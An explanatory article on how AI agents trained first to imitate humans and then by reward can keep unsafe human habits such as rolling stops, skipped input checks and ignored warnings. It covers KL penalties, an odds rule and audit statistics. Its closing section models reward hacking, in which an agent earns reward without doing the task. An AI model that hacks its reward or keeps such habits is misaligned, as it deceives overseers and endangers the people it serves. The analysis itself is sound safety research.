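# Unsafe human habits in AI agents trained first on human behaviour and then by reward

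## How agents learn from people first and from reward second

Many AI agents learn in two stages. Developers first train a neural network to copy people, using recordings of human driving, published computer code or logs of people working at a screen. They then improve the network by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Copying gives the agent skills that would take very long to learn by trial and error. It also passes on people's shortcuts, such as rolling through stop signs, leaving out checks on the data a program receives, and clicking past warnings without reading them. Reinforcement learning may remove such a habit, leave it unchanged or make it more common.

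A company might train a driving agent to copy drivers who roll through 60% of stop signs, slowing down without fully stopping. The company then trains the agent further with a reward for reaching its destination quickly without crashing. That reward has no term for stop signs. Rolling through a stop sign saves a second or two and very rarely leads to a crash, so the second stage may not teach the agent to stop.

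The 60% is a round but realistic number. For *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*, Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022) fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of 32 drivers around Omaha, Nebraska, for four weeks. The drivers made no full stop in 62% of the 3,004 stop-sign approaches the team coded, and rolled in about half of all approaches. The sample was not random, because 18 of the drivers had type 1 diabetes, the condition under study. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* reported that only about 24% of more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections stopped fully, while nearly 71% rolled. These rates depend on the definition of a full stop, which for Barnwal and colleagues meant standing for at least two seconds.

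A behaviour's base rate is how often it occurs in the human data, or in the agent before reward training. It can vary a good deal with the situation. The Omaha drivers failed to stop 80% of the time when no crossing vehicle was present, and 15% of the time when one affected their driving. People roll through mostly when the junction looks empty, and an agent that copies them well will learn to do the same.

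### Copying the human action

The first stage turns driving into a prediction problem. The developer collects demonstrations, which are recorded examples of people doing the task, and cuts them into pairs: a situation *s* (what the cameras and speedometer showed) and the action *a* that the person took. A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the person's action. It adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimise

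L(θ) = −average of log πθ(a | s) over the recorded pairs.

The lower the probability the policy gave to what the person did, the larger the loss.

Suppose the car has only two options at the line, roll or stop. A policy that rolls with probability *p* has an expected loss of −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. A policy that rolled at only one sign in ten would have a loss of 1.42, and training would push it back towards 60%. The loss measures only agreement with people, so at this stage lawful driving counts as an error wherever people drive unlawfully.

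In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving planner this way. They cut recorded trajectories into short standard movements, each a small displacement and change of heading, and trained a network to predict the next movement of every vehicle in the scene. The driving it learned to copy included speeding, which they found in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a large public collection of recorded driving.

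An agent's imitation prior is the set of action probabilities it has learned from human data before reward training begins. The agent may not act at those rates. If the software always executes the most probable action, an agent with a 60% probability of rolling through a stop sign will roll through every one. A network that outputs a single speed instead of a set of probabilities can have a similar problem. If 40% of drivers stop and 60% pass at 5 mph, the speed that minimises squared error is 3 mph, so the agent rolls slowly through every sign. A developer who knows how often humans roll through stop signs therefore still has to measure how often the agent does.

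Cloned agents also make mistakes that no person made. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that training covers the situations the demonstrator reached, whereas the deployed agent faces situations its own earlier actions produced. A small steering error puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, and a car that decides 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions a minute.

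### Improving the copy by reward

Reward training is reinforcement learning applied to a policy that has already learned from human data. In the stop-sign case, the cloned policy drives the same route many times in a simulator. The policy chooses actions by probability, so at a given sign the car sometimes rolls through and sometimes stops. A reward function scores each attempt, with a higher score for a quick arrival and a much lower one for a crash. The training algorithm then calculates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward followed it than the policy receives on average from that situation. It updates the policy, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then drives the route again.

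Learning from reward depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose outcomes the agent does not yet know. The algorithm can compute an advantage only for actions that the agent takes in the sampled attempts. If a policy almost never stops at empty junctions, the algorithm gets almost no evidence about stopping there.

Algorithms differ in how they obtain the average. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method, trains a second network to estimate it. Group-based methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), first developed for mathematical reasoning in language models, don't need that network. They sample a group of attempts at the same task, subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a coding agent attempts a task eight times. Two attempts pass the tests and earn 1, and six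 fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Tang and colleagues used GRPO for their planner's second stage, but they had to change the scaling because it gave too little weight to rare safety violations.

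Most versions of the recipe also hold the agent near its starting point. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy, called the reference policy and written π0, and charges the new policy for moving away from it. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(a | s) / π0(a | s)] over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The whole charge is the KL penalty, and β is its weight. Tang and colleagues include it to keep the human-like driving from the first stage. The penalty has no way of telling good human driving from bad, however. It makes unlearning a roll costly in just the way it makes forgetting how to merge costly.

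Some developers combine the two stages. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a driving agent whose objective includes both a cloning term and a reward term throughout training. The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. The agent gets no reward for obeying traffic rules and, in the paper's words, "inherits this behavior via imitation". Discarding the human data is therefore not an easy fix, because the agent learns lawful as well as unlawful driving from it.

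### The same recipe for code and for computer use

Pretraining a language model is behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is again minus the log-probability of the token the writer wrote. Developers build coding agents on these models, and agents that use a mouse and keyboard usually start from models that also process images.

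| Agent | Situation → action | Human data | Typical reward | Habit at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving planner | Road scene → next stretch of the car's path | Recorded human driving | Progress without a collision | Rolling through stop signs |
| Coding agent | Task and files so far → next token of code or command | Published code and writing about code | The tests pass | Leaving out input checks |
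| Computer-use agent | Instruction and screenshot → click or keystroke | Recorded sessions of people at work, on top of web text and images | A checker finds the task finished | Clicking past warnings |

Some records show unsafe habits more clearly than others. A driving log contains the car's speed at the stop line, so it shows whether the driver rolled through. When a programmer leaves out an input check, nothing in the code marks the omission, and it may be harmless if another part of the program checks the input. A recorded click on "Continue" looks the same whether or not the person read the warning.

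"Human data" is also a looser term for language models than for cars, because other models may have written some of it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematical text and code, then applied PPO or GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Other language models had written the worked solutions in the training data. An agent can therefore pick up a human habit from an older model that learned it from people.

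### When a habit counts as inherited

A habit counts as inherited if people do it, it carries a risk, and the agent does it because people did. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because the same behaviour, such as rolling through a stop sign, can have several causes.

In the best-known real case, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in August 2023 in a car running version 12 of Tesla's driving software, which the company had trained on video of human drivers. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the car slowed at a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop, a far lower share than in the counts from Omaha and Connecticut. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The natural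 reading is that the car learned to roll through stop signs from human drivers, but proving this would require a comparison with the same system trained on drivers who stop. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on regulatory approval, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", but selecting good drivers may not help much, because if nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, most good drivers do too.

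An earlier Tesla rolling stop was instead designed by engineers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, covers 53,822 cars with this function. It let a car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the software detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians, visibility was sufficient and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no collisions from it, but according to the filing, entering without a full stop may increase the risk of one. Tesla disabled the function with a software update. An inherited habit can't be switched off separately like this, because it is stored in the same network weights as the rest of the driving.

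A driving model can also roll through a stop because it copies people inaccurately. In *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model on clips in which the human driver stopped. The standard model rolled through in 9.0% of them. A version with a better-organised memory of the preceding five seconds did so in 7.0%, which suggests that the errors came partly from what the model retained about the scene. The model may still have learned some of the remaining rolls from the many other drivers in its training data.

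An agent can also find shortcuts through reward alone. A car that has never seen a human drive and is trained only to arrive quickly may learn to roll through stop signs because doing so saves time. Cleaning the human data would not fix this; only changing the reward or adding a hard constraint would. When an agent is trained on human behaviour and then by reward, the two causes can add up, because the agent can learn the habit from people and the reward for speed can then strengthen it.

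Poor compliance alone is weak evidence of which cause is at work. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested driving planners in simulated scenes built around 34 traffic signs. The standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9–9.0% of cases. One of them, CaRL, learned from a reward for completing routes and so had no human habits to inherit. Another, PlanT-2, was trained by imitation and scored 5.9%, but its inputs did not include the signs, so it would have missed them however the drivers it imitated behaved. Adding the signs to its inputs and training it further on rule-abiding trajectories raised its score to 72.3%.

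### Two questions about the human start

Anyone who trains or evaluates such an agent needs to know when learning from people first makes early training safer, and when it leaves a hazard that later training by reward does not remove.

One argument for starting with imitation is safety. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a road or in a live company account. *Imitation Is Not Enough* offers some indirect support. Its reward-only agent swerved and accelerated abruptly, and on the hardest 1% of test segments it crashed or left the road 4.33% of the time, against 2.59% for the agent trained on both imitation and reward. Both agents were tested after training, so these figures don't show how much damage each would have done while learning.

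Lock-in is the opposite outcome, in which a habit survives reward training because the reward does not select against it or because the agent hardly ever tries the safe alternative. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar with answer styles rather than unsafe acts. One of their models began reward training with 62% of its answers in one style and 28% in a more accurate one, and it switched to the more accurate style within a single pass over the training questions. They then doubled the amount of the less accurate style in the pretraining data. The new model started from a similar split and was still more accurate in the other style, but reward training moved it almost entirely to the less accurate one, and its overall accuracy fell.

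## Finding unsafe habits in the human data and in the cloned agent

Whether reward training can remove an unsafe habit depends partly on how common the habit is beforehand, so a developer needs to measure that first. In an audit, the developer writes down what counts as unsafe, runs an automatic checker for each rule over all the demonstrations, has people read a random sample of them, and then tests the cloned policy against the same rules.

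### Writing the rules and running the checkers

A rule has to be exact enough that a person and a program applying it give the same answer. A rule for stop signs must specify a speed, a duration and a place. Barnwal and colleagues required a halt of two seconds. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* defined a full stop as a speed of about zero near the line, a rolling stop as clear braking to under 5 mph, and anything faster as no stop. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, classes a complete stop on the line or the crosswalk as partial compliance. The software behind *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) treats a car at a stop sign as stopped at 0.5 metres per second (about 1.1 mph) or less. A driver who brakes to 1 mph for an instant and pulls away would meet that threshold but fail the two-second rule.

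People also disagree about whether a roll is always a fault. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* measured "California rolls" in Los Angeles and suggested that automated cars could use such data to drive more like humans, for example to avoid rear-end crashes. A developer who agrees will write a more lenient rule. Either way, the developer should write down the rule before counting, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the definition that gives the lower number.

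Automated checkers can cover far more driving than people could watch, but they also count recording errors as bad driving. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a safe-distance rule to 14.3 million data points from recordings by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others broke it by small margins. A small cluster of violations was extreme, but in many of these the tracking software had placed two vehicles in overlapping positions.

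### Reading a random sample

A checker finds only the habits that someone thought to write a rule for. Reading a random sample can turn up others. If a habit occurs in a fraction *p* of demonstrations, the chance that *n* random demonstrations contain at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a habit at least once, a developer needs to check n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) demonstrations, or roughly 3/p, where p is the share of demonstrations that contain the habit. That is about 300 demonstrations for a habit present in 1% of them, and about 3,000 for one present in 0.1%. If 300 demonstrations contain no case, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

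In practice the sample usually has to be larger. If readers notice the habit only half the time, they need twice as many demonstrations. If one clip in 20 includes a stop sign, 300 clips contain about 15 stop signs, so it is better to sample approaches to stop signs than clips. Clips from the same driver also resemble each other. If each driver supplies *m* clips, and the correlation between them is ρ, then *n* clips are equivalent to about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent clips. With ten clips per driver and a correlation of 0.1, 300 clips are equivalent to about 158. Barnwal and colleagues, whose clips came from only 32 drivers, used a statistical model that let the tendency towards unsafe stops vary between drivers and between junctions.

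Estimating how often a habit occurs takes more data than finding one example of it. If drivers roll through 60% of 300 independent approaches, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. If the drivers' true rate is 60% and the agent's is 65%, a test needs around 1,500 approaches from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Readers should also look at clips that the checker passed. Suppose it flags 500 clips out of 10,000. Readers look at 100 of these and confirm 80, which suggests about 400 real cases. They then read 300 of the 9,500 unflagged clips and find three cases, or 1%, which suggests 95 more. The total estimate is 495 cases, or about 5% of the data. The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on only three cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 275 missed cases.

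### How often people do it

Tang and colleagues report speeding in over 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a driving dataset. This figure does not show how long the drivers sped or by how much. The researchers also found scenes with uncomfortable manoeuvres and some with a critically low time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two vehicles would crash if neither changed course or speed.

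Barnwal and colleagues analysed 1,660 approaches to stop signs in which no other vehicle or pedestrian affected the driver. Drivers stopped fully in 21% of them, rolled in 62%, and went through without slowing in 17%. Seeing a crossing vehicle made little difference, since 78% of approaches where one was present but did not affect the driver still had no full stop. In the count by NBC Connecticut, only 5.5% of vehicles did not stop at all. An audit should count drivers who go through without slowing separately from those who roll, because a car at full speed leaves much less time to react.

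*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest field study of browser warnings, recorded what users did after more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For phishing warnings, the rates were 9.1% and 18.0%. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, they were 33.0% and 70.2%.

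Some of these clicks are more careless than others. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so clicking past one was almost always unsafe. Many SSL warnings come from badly configured servers rather than attackers, so a user who clicks past one may have judged it correctly. The rates also depend on how often the browser repeats a warning and which warnings are included. Firefox could remember a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning at every visit. A user who turned back from one site and clicked through to another nine times would have a rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Firefox's 33.0% covers only warnings that filled the whole tab. Including those in embedded frames, which users might not notice, brought the rate down to 4.3%.

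Earlier laboratory studies had found higher rates, often between 55% and 100%. In one that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said being in the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. People who are paid to record demonstrations for a computer-use agent are in a similar setting, so their recordings may contain more careless clicks than ordinary use does.

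Code is the hardest of the three to measure. The usual method is static analysis, in which a program searches source code for known patterns of weakness. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran the analyser CodeQL over AI-attributed files in public GitHub repositories and found 77 types of weakness across 861 files, or 12.1% of the total. The files sit in the same public repositories from which developers collect training code, but the figure isn't a human base rate because the files are attributed to AI. The true share could be higher, because an analyser easily overlooks a missing input check, or lower, because some of the flagged code may never receive hostile input.

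Human programmers also spread flaws by copying each other's code. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) describes "orphan vulnerabilities", which remain in copies of code after the original project has fixed them. It argues that The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models, probably contains vulnerable code for this reason. Copying also affects the sampling arithmetic, because 300 files that share one flawed function are not 300 independent observations.

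### Measuring the cloned policy

The developer then applies the same rules to the cloned policy while it acts on its own. Comparing its predictions with recorded actions is easier but can hide a habit. Liang and colleagues point out that a rolling stop can score well on average distance from the recorded path, while a full stop that comes slightly late scores worse. They instead report how often the car stops when it should, how often it rolls through, and how often it sets off again after stopping. The last measure is needed because a car that never left the line would also never roll through.

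Averages also give little weight to rare actions. Kieto balanced the recordings by manoeuvre, yet 89% of the short training windows showed straight driving and only 2% contained any braking. Later in training, the error on held-out data fell by about half, but the score for detecting turns rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. A policy could likewise lower its average error without getting any better at stopping.

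A fair way to compare coding agents with humans is to run the same analyser over their solutions to the same tasks. Benchmark studies of generated code typically have no matched human baseline, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared the two and found that, in Python, human code and code from each of three models contained between 43 and 45 types of weakness, but the number of instances differed greatly. OS command injection, in which a program passes unsafe input to the operating system as a command, appeared 2,243 times in the human code, 10,908 times in DeepSeek's and 13,419 times in ChatGPT's.

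If the models had copied people's habits at the rate they occur in people's code, comparable samples would have given similar counts. Some of the excess could still be inherited, because a model that always writes the most common version of a function will repeat a majority habit every time. The models may also understand the code less well than the programmers did, or have learned from other models' output, and the counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

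### Unsafe acts with other causes

An unsafe act in a cloned agent may come from compounding error rather than from unsafe people. Compounding error occurs when the agent's own small mistakes carry it into unfamiliar situations. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per decision in familiar situations. In the worst case everything after the first error goes wrong, so an error at step *t* of *T* spoils T − t steps. The expected number of bad decisions is then about εT²/2. With one error in 10,000 decisions and 1,200 decisions a minute, a one-minute drive would contain 72 bad decisions, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving. To check for this, a tester can run the agent twice, starting it once from a recorded position just before the stop sign and once a minute's drive away. If the agent rolls through the sign only after the longer drive, that points to compounding error.

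Causal confusion means the agent has learned to respond to something that merely accompanied the right action. In recorded driving, a car's current speed predicts its speed a moment later very well. A policy can therefore predict well by keeping its current speed and responding little to the sign. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) cites evidence that planners that receive their own past motion predict recorded driving well but do worse when they drive. The paper's planner therefore receives only its current state.

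Testers can expose causal confusion by changing one thing in the scene. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes simulated junctions where the stop sign governs the agent's road, and others where it governs only the cross street and the agent should continue without braking needlessly. An agent that brakes at both is probably reacting to seeing a sign or a junction. The final test used only two junctions of the first kind and five of the second, so its 1,641 test states are much less varied than 1,641 unrelated scenes would be.

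Such a test also needs a human comparison. Whether the Omaha drivers stopped depended far more on traffic than on the sign, so an agent that stops only for crossing cars may have copied people accurately.

A third possibility is that the person could see something the agent can't, which is called the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers in clear weather and then drives in fog. The car copies their speed. It should go slower because it can't see as far, but no demonstration shows it how.

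A maze experiment isolated the effect. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was, while the cloned agent could see only nearby squares. The agent never learned to search because the demonstrator never had to. When both had the full view, or both had the limited one, cloning quickly reached the maximum score. An agent trained by reward alone, with the limited view and no demonstrations, learned to search. So neither cloning nor the limited view was enough to cause the failure without the mismatch between what the demonstrator and the agent could see.

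They then cloned recorded driving in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's data, under six viewing conditions. They compared cloning alone with cloning plus a small reward term that penalised collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which the agent collided or left the road.

| What the agent could see | Collision, cloning only | Collision, with reward | Off road, cloning only | Off road, with reward |
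|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.24 | 21.17 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| Everything, but with about 3 m of error in its own position | 22.26 | 20.94 | 8.73 | 7.25 |
| A circle of 6 m | 23.47 | 22.73 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| A circle of 4 m | 24.30 | 24.25 | 7.18 | 4.28 |
| A 120° cone of 4 m | 25.16 | 24.65 | 8.34 | 7.00 |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.00 | 21.70 | 7.96 | 6.85 |

The driving results are less clear than the maze results. With cloning alone, cutting the view to a 4 m circle raised collisions by about two points but slightly lowered the share of scenarios in which the car left the road. The reward term also helped the agent with the full view, so some of the term's benefit may have come from correcting compounding errors. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full recording leaves out things a driver perceives, such as horns. If they are right, the experiment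 had no condition without a gap between what the driver perceived and what the agent saw.

There is also some doubt about who was driving in the Waymo recordings. Grislain and colleagues describe them as human driving, but *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* treats the recording car in the same collection as an autonomous vehicle. Anyone auditing driving data should find out who was driving before attributing a habit to humans.

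An imitation gap, where the human could see something the agent can't, can make an inherited habit more dangerous. Rolling through a stop sign is a small risk for a driver who has seen that the side road is empty, but a larger one for an agent that copies the driver while its side camera is blocked.

Plain incompetence is probably a common cause. The agent may not detect the sign, or may brake too late. Comparing its behaviour across situations helps distinguish incompetence from imitation. An agent that fails to stop far more often at empty junctions than in crossing traffic, as the Omaha drivers did, has probably copied people, while one that fails half the time in both situations is more likely to be missing signs. An agent may also discover a shortcut through reward training, in which case the cloned policy may not have shown it.

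### Testing for inheritance

The most direct test is to train several copies of the agent on data that differ only in how common the habit is. Drivers might roll through the stop sign in 0%, 30% and 60% of the clips, with the number of clips, the junctions and the traffic kept the same. A few training runs at each level show how much the result varies by chance. Suppose the agents roll through 12%, 34% and 58% of signs. Their rate rises by about 0.77 percentage points for every point in the data, so most of the rolling at the top level comes from the demonstrations. The 12% rate among agents trained on no rolls has another cause.

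The agent's rate of rolling may not rise in proportion to the rate in the data. If the junctions are all alike, an agent that always takes its most probable action should switch from stopping at every junction to rolling through every junction once rolls exceed half the data. A developer who tested only datasets with 60% and 80% rolls would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the agent had not inherited the habit.

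People roll mostly at empty junctions, so deleting the clips of rolls would also delete most of the empty junctions, and the agent might get worse there for lack of practice. Replacing each roll with a full stop at a similar junction avoids this. With language models, few developers can afford to repeat pretraining at several levels. They can vary a smaller set of later training data or use a smaller model, but the result applies only to that data or that model. The test also has to continue through reward training, because the effect of a change in the data may appear only then, as happened with the answer styles that Zhao and colleagues studied.

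A narrower test is to compare the agent with one trained with the same reward and simulator but without human data. If the second agent also rolls through stop signs, the habit can arise without people's example, though the first agent may still have learned it from them. If the second agent doesn't, the human data become a more likely cause, but it may drive too badly to reach many stop signs, or may never have tried rolling through one. This comparison is hardly possible for coding agents, since a model that has never seen human text can't read the task. The practical substitute is a model trained on data from which the developer has removed the habit, which is the zero level of the first test.

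The easiest test compares violation rates before and after reward training. The developer keeps the frozen reference policy, runs it and the final policy on the same scenes with the same settings, and counts violations of the same rules. A habit already present in the reference policy did not start with this round of reward training, though it may come from a failure of cloning rather than from people. A fall in the rate shows that reward training reduced the habit, but not where the habit came from.

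A habit first seen after reward training may have already been present at a rate too low to notice, rather than discovered through reward. If the reference policy shows no case in 3,000 runs, the habit's true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a million training attempts would give the algorithm about 1,000 cases to reinforce.

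## Predicting what reward will do to a habit

To predict what reward training will do to a habit, a developer needs the habit's base rate and its reward gap. The reward gap, written Δr, is the average reward of the unsafe action minus that of the safe one in the same situation. If rolling through a stop sign earns more reward than stopping, the gap is positive. When training includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its imitation-trained starting point, the developer can use a short formula to predict the effect from the base rate and the gap.

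### The odds rule

In a given situation, training looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)],

where r(a) is the average reward of action *a*, π0 is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must be the same for every action. That derivative is r(a) − β log [π(a) / π0(a)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving gives

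π*(a) ∝ π0(a) · exp(r(a) / β),

where ∝ leaves out the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the unsafe action's probability by the safe one's cancels that factor and leaves the odds rule:

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / β).

If drivers roll through 60% of stop signs, their odds of rolling are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With β = 0.05, an agent that copied them would end up as follows.

| Reward gap Δr | New odds of rolling | Share of signs rolled through |
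|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 11.1 | 92% |
| +0.05 | 4.08 | 80% |
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| −0.05 | 0.55 | 36% |
| −0.15 | 0.075 | 7% |
| −0.25 | 0.010 | 1% |

If rolling and stopping get the same reward, the agent keeps rolling at the 60% rate it learned from people. A time saving worth 0.05 raises the rate to about 80%. To cut it to 1%, the reward for rolling must be about 0.25 lower than the reward for stopping. Because rolling still saves time worth 0.05, the developer has to set a penalty of about 0.30 for each roll. A penalty of 0.05 would only cancel the time saving and leave the rate at 60%. Halving β would halve the reward difference needed, but it would also hold the agent less closely to everything else it learned from people.

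Both the gap and the base rate depend on the situation, and a single average over all junctions would hide the differences. For an agent that copied the Omaha drivers, a gap of +0.05 would raise the rate of rolling from 80% to 92% at empty junctions, and from 15% to 32% in front of crossing cars. But rolling in front of a crossing car is much more likely to cause a crash, so the gap there is probably negative.

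The rule gives the end point of training, assuming that training runs until nothing improves and that the policy can adjust its behaviour in each situation separately. Real runs usually stop earlier, and one network handles every situation, so the rule predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its exact size.

### Why rare crashes do not correct the habit

Rolling sometimes causes a crash, which lowers the agent's reward, but the crash penalty can be too small to correct the habit without a separate penalty for rolling. Suppose one roll in 100,000 ends in a crash and the crash penalty is 1,000. The expected harm per roll is 0.01, a fifth of the value of the time saved. The net gap is +0.04, and under the odds rule the agent rolls 77% of the time, well above the human rate. To reduce this to 1% through the crash penalty alone, the developer would have to set it at 30,000.

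This calculation also uses the true crash rate, which the training algorithm has to estimate from attempts. An agent that rolls through 60% of 100,000 signs makes 60,000 rolls, and the chance that none of them ends in a crash is (1 − 0.00001)^60,000, or about 55%. In those runs, rolling appears to save time and do no harm. One crash gives a measured harm of 1,000 / 60,000 ≈ 0.017 per roll, still less than the time saved. The measured harm reaches 0.05 only with three or more crashes, which happens in about 2% of such runs.

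Raising the crash penalty may not help either if the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight crashes and the other seven earn about the same reward. The crashed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1,000 or 30,000. If all eight attempts were rolls, the seven that didn't crash get +0.38 each, which together cancel the −2.65, so the group doesn't push the policy away from rolling. Tang and colleagues changed the scaling in their planner for this reason. Penalizing the roll itself gives a signal at every roll instead of one in 100,000.

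### When both actions earn the same

Under the odds rule, a habit stays at its base rate when the gap is zero. Whether this happens in real training depends on how the algorithm updates the policy, and two standard models of learning predict different results.

Replicator dynamics comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the mix of types in a population changes. The share of each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff above the average. For a policy, this means

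dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · A(a),

where A(a) is the action's advantage over the policy's average reward. The log of the odds between two actions then changes at the rate r1 − r2. After training for a time *t*, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(Δr · t), which is the odds rule with *t* in place of 1/β. Training for longer without a penalty therefore has the same effect as training to the end with a weaker one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin, who showed that a simple trial-and-error learning rule follows this equation when its steps are very small. Two equally rewarded actions keep their ratio throughout.

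The plain softmax policy gradient gives a different answer. Here the policy holds a score θ(a) for each action, and the probabilities are proportional to exp θ(a). Following the gradient of the average reward changes each score at the rate π(a) · A(a). The log of the ratio π1/π2 equals θ1 − θ2, so when both actions earn the same and share an advantage A,

d/dt log(π1/π2) = A(π1 − π2).

With only these two actions, A is zero and nothing changes. If the policy might also take a worse third action, the first two are better than average, so A is positive for both, and the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that this ratio strictly increases while the worse options vanish, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

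Suppose a car trained to copy human drivers rolls through 45% of stop signs, stops properly at 30%, and gets stuck at the line at the other 25%. Rolling and stopping each earn 1, so the reward favours neither, and getting stuck earns 0. Under replicator dynamics, the car learns not to get stuck and ends up rolling through 60% of signs and stopping at 40%. Under the softmax gradient, rolls make up about 76% of its successful passes by the time it gets stuck at 1% of signs.

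The models differ in how strongly they reinforce a rare action. In replicator dynamics, two actions with the same advantage gain the same amount of log-probability, however often the policy takes them. In the softmax gradient, an action's score moves in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so the more common action gets the larger update. The optimum under a KL penalty doesn't depend on the path training takes, and a softmax policy trained with the penalty for long enough would return to the original ratio between the two actions. Without a penalty, or if training stops early, the policy may not return to that ratio.

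Neither model describes a large neural network exactly, because an update for one situation also changes the policy in others. For a habit that most people have, a developer would do better to treat the base rate as a likely minimum than as the forecast. The same effect improves safety when most people act safely.

Training also estimates these updates from a limited number of attempts, so chance affects the result. Geodesic, a research group, simulated 20 runs in which two actions earned the same reward and started out equally likely. The exact gradient would have kept the actions tied, but with sampling the runs ended with quite different splits, because the action that came up more often in the first few steps gained a lead that later updates extended. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the spread. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of what the same recipe would do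 to a habit in another run.

### A shortcut that starts rare but pays more

Geodesic also modelled a case with a positive gap. A faithful attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the agent can solve only 80% of the tasks properly. A hack, which collects the reward without doing the task, always earns 1. Any other attempt earns 0.

If the policy starts equally likely to try the hack or the faithful approach, it ends up hacking. If the hack starts out much rarer, the policy learns the faithful approach first. Early on, when nearly every attempt fails, the log-odds of hacking change at a rate of about h − 0.8f, where *h* and *f* are the probabilities of the hack and the faithful attempt. The odds of hacking therefore fall as long as the hack is less than 80% as likely as the faithful attempt.

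That lead is temporary. Once nearly every attempt is faithful, the average reward is about 0.8, so another faithful attempt has an advantage of about zero and a hack has an advantage of +0.2. The log-odds of hacking then grow at 0.4h(1 − h), which is slow when *h* is small but never zero. With enough training, the policy shifts to the hack. Sampling makes the outcome less certain, since some simulated runs learned the hack from starting points that looked safe under the exact gradient.

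A strong enough KL penalty can prevent this shift. For a hack that starts at one attempt in 1,000, with nearly all the others faithful, the odds rule gives a final rate of 5% at β = 0.05 and 96% at β = 0.02. Likewise, if an agent is cloned from drivers who nearly always stop and the reward favours speed, the careful demonstrations delay rolling stops but don't rule them out.

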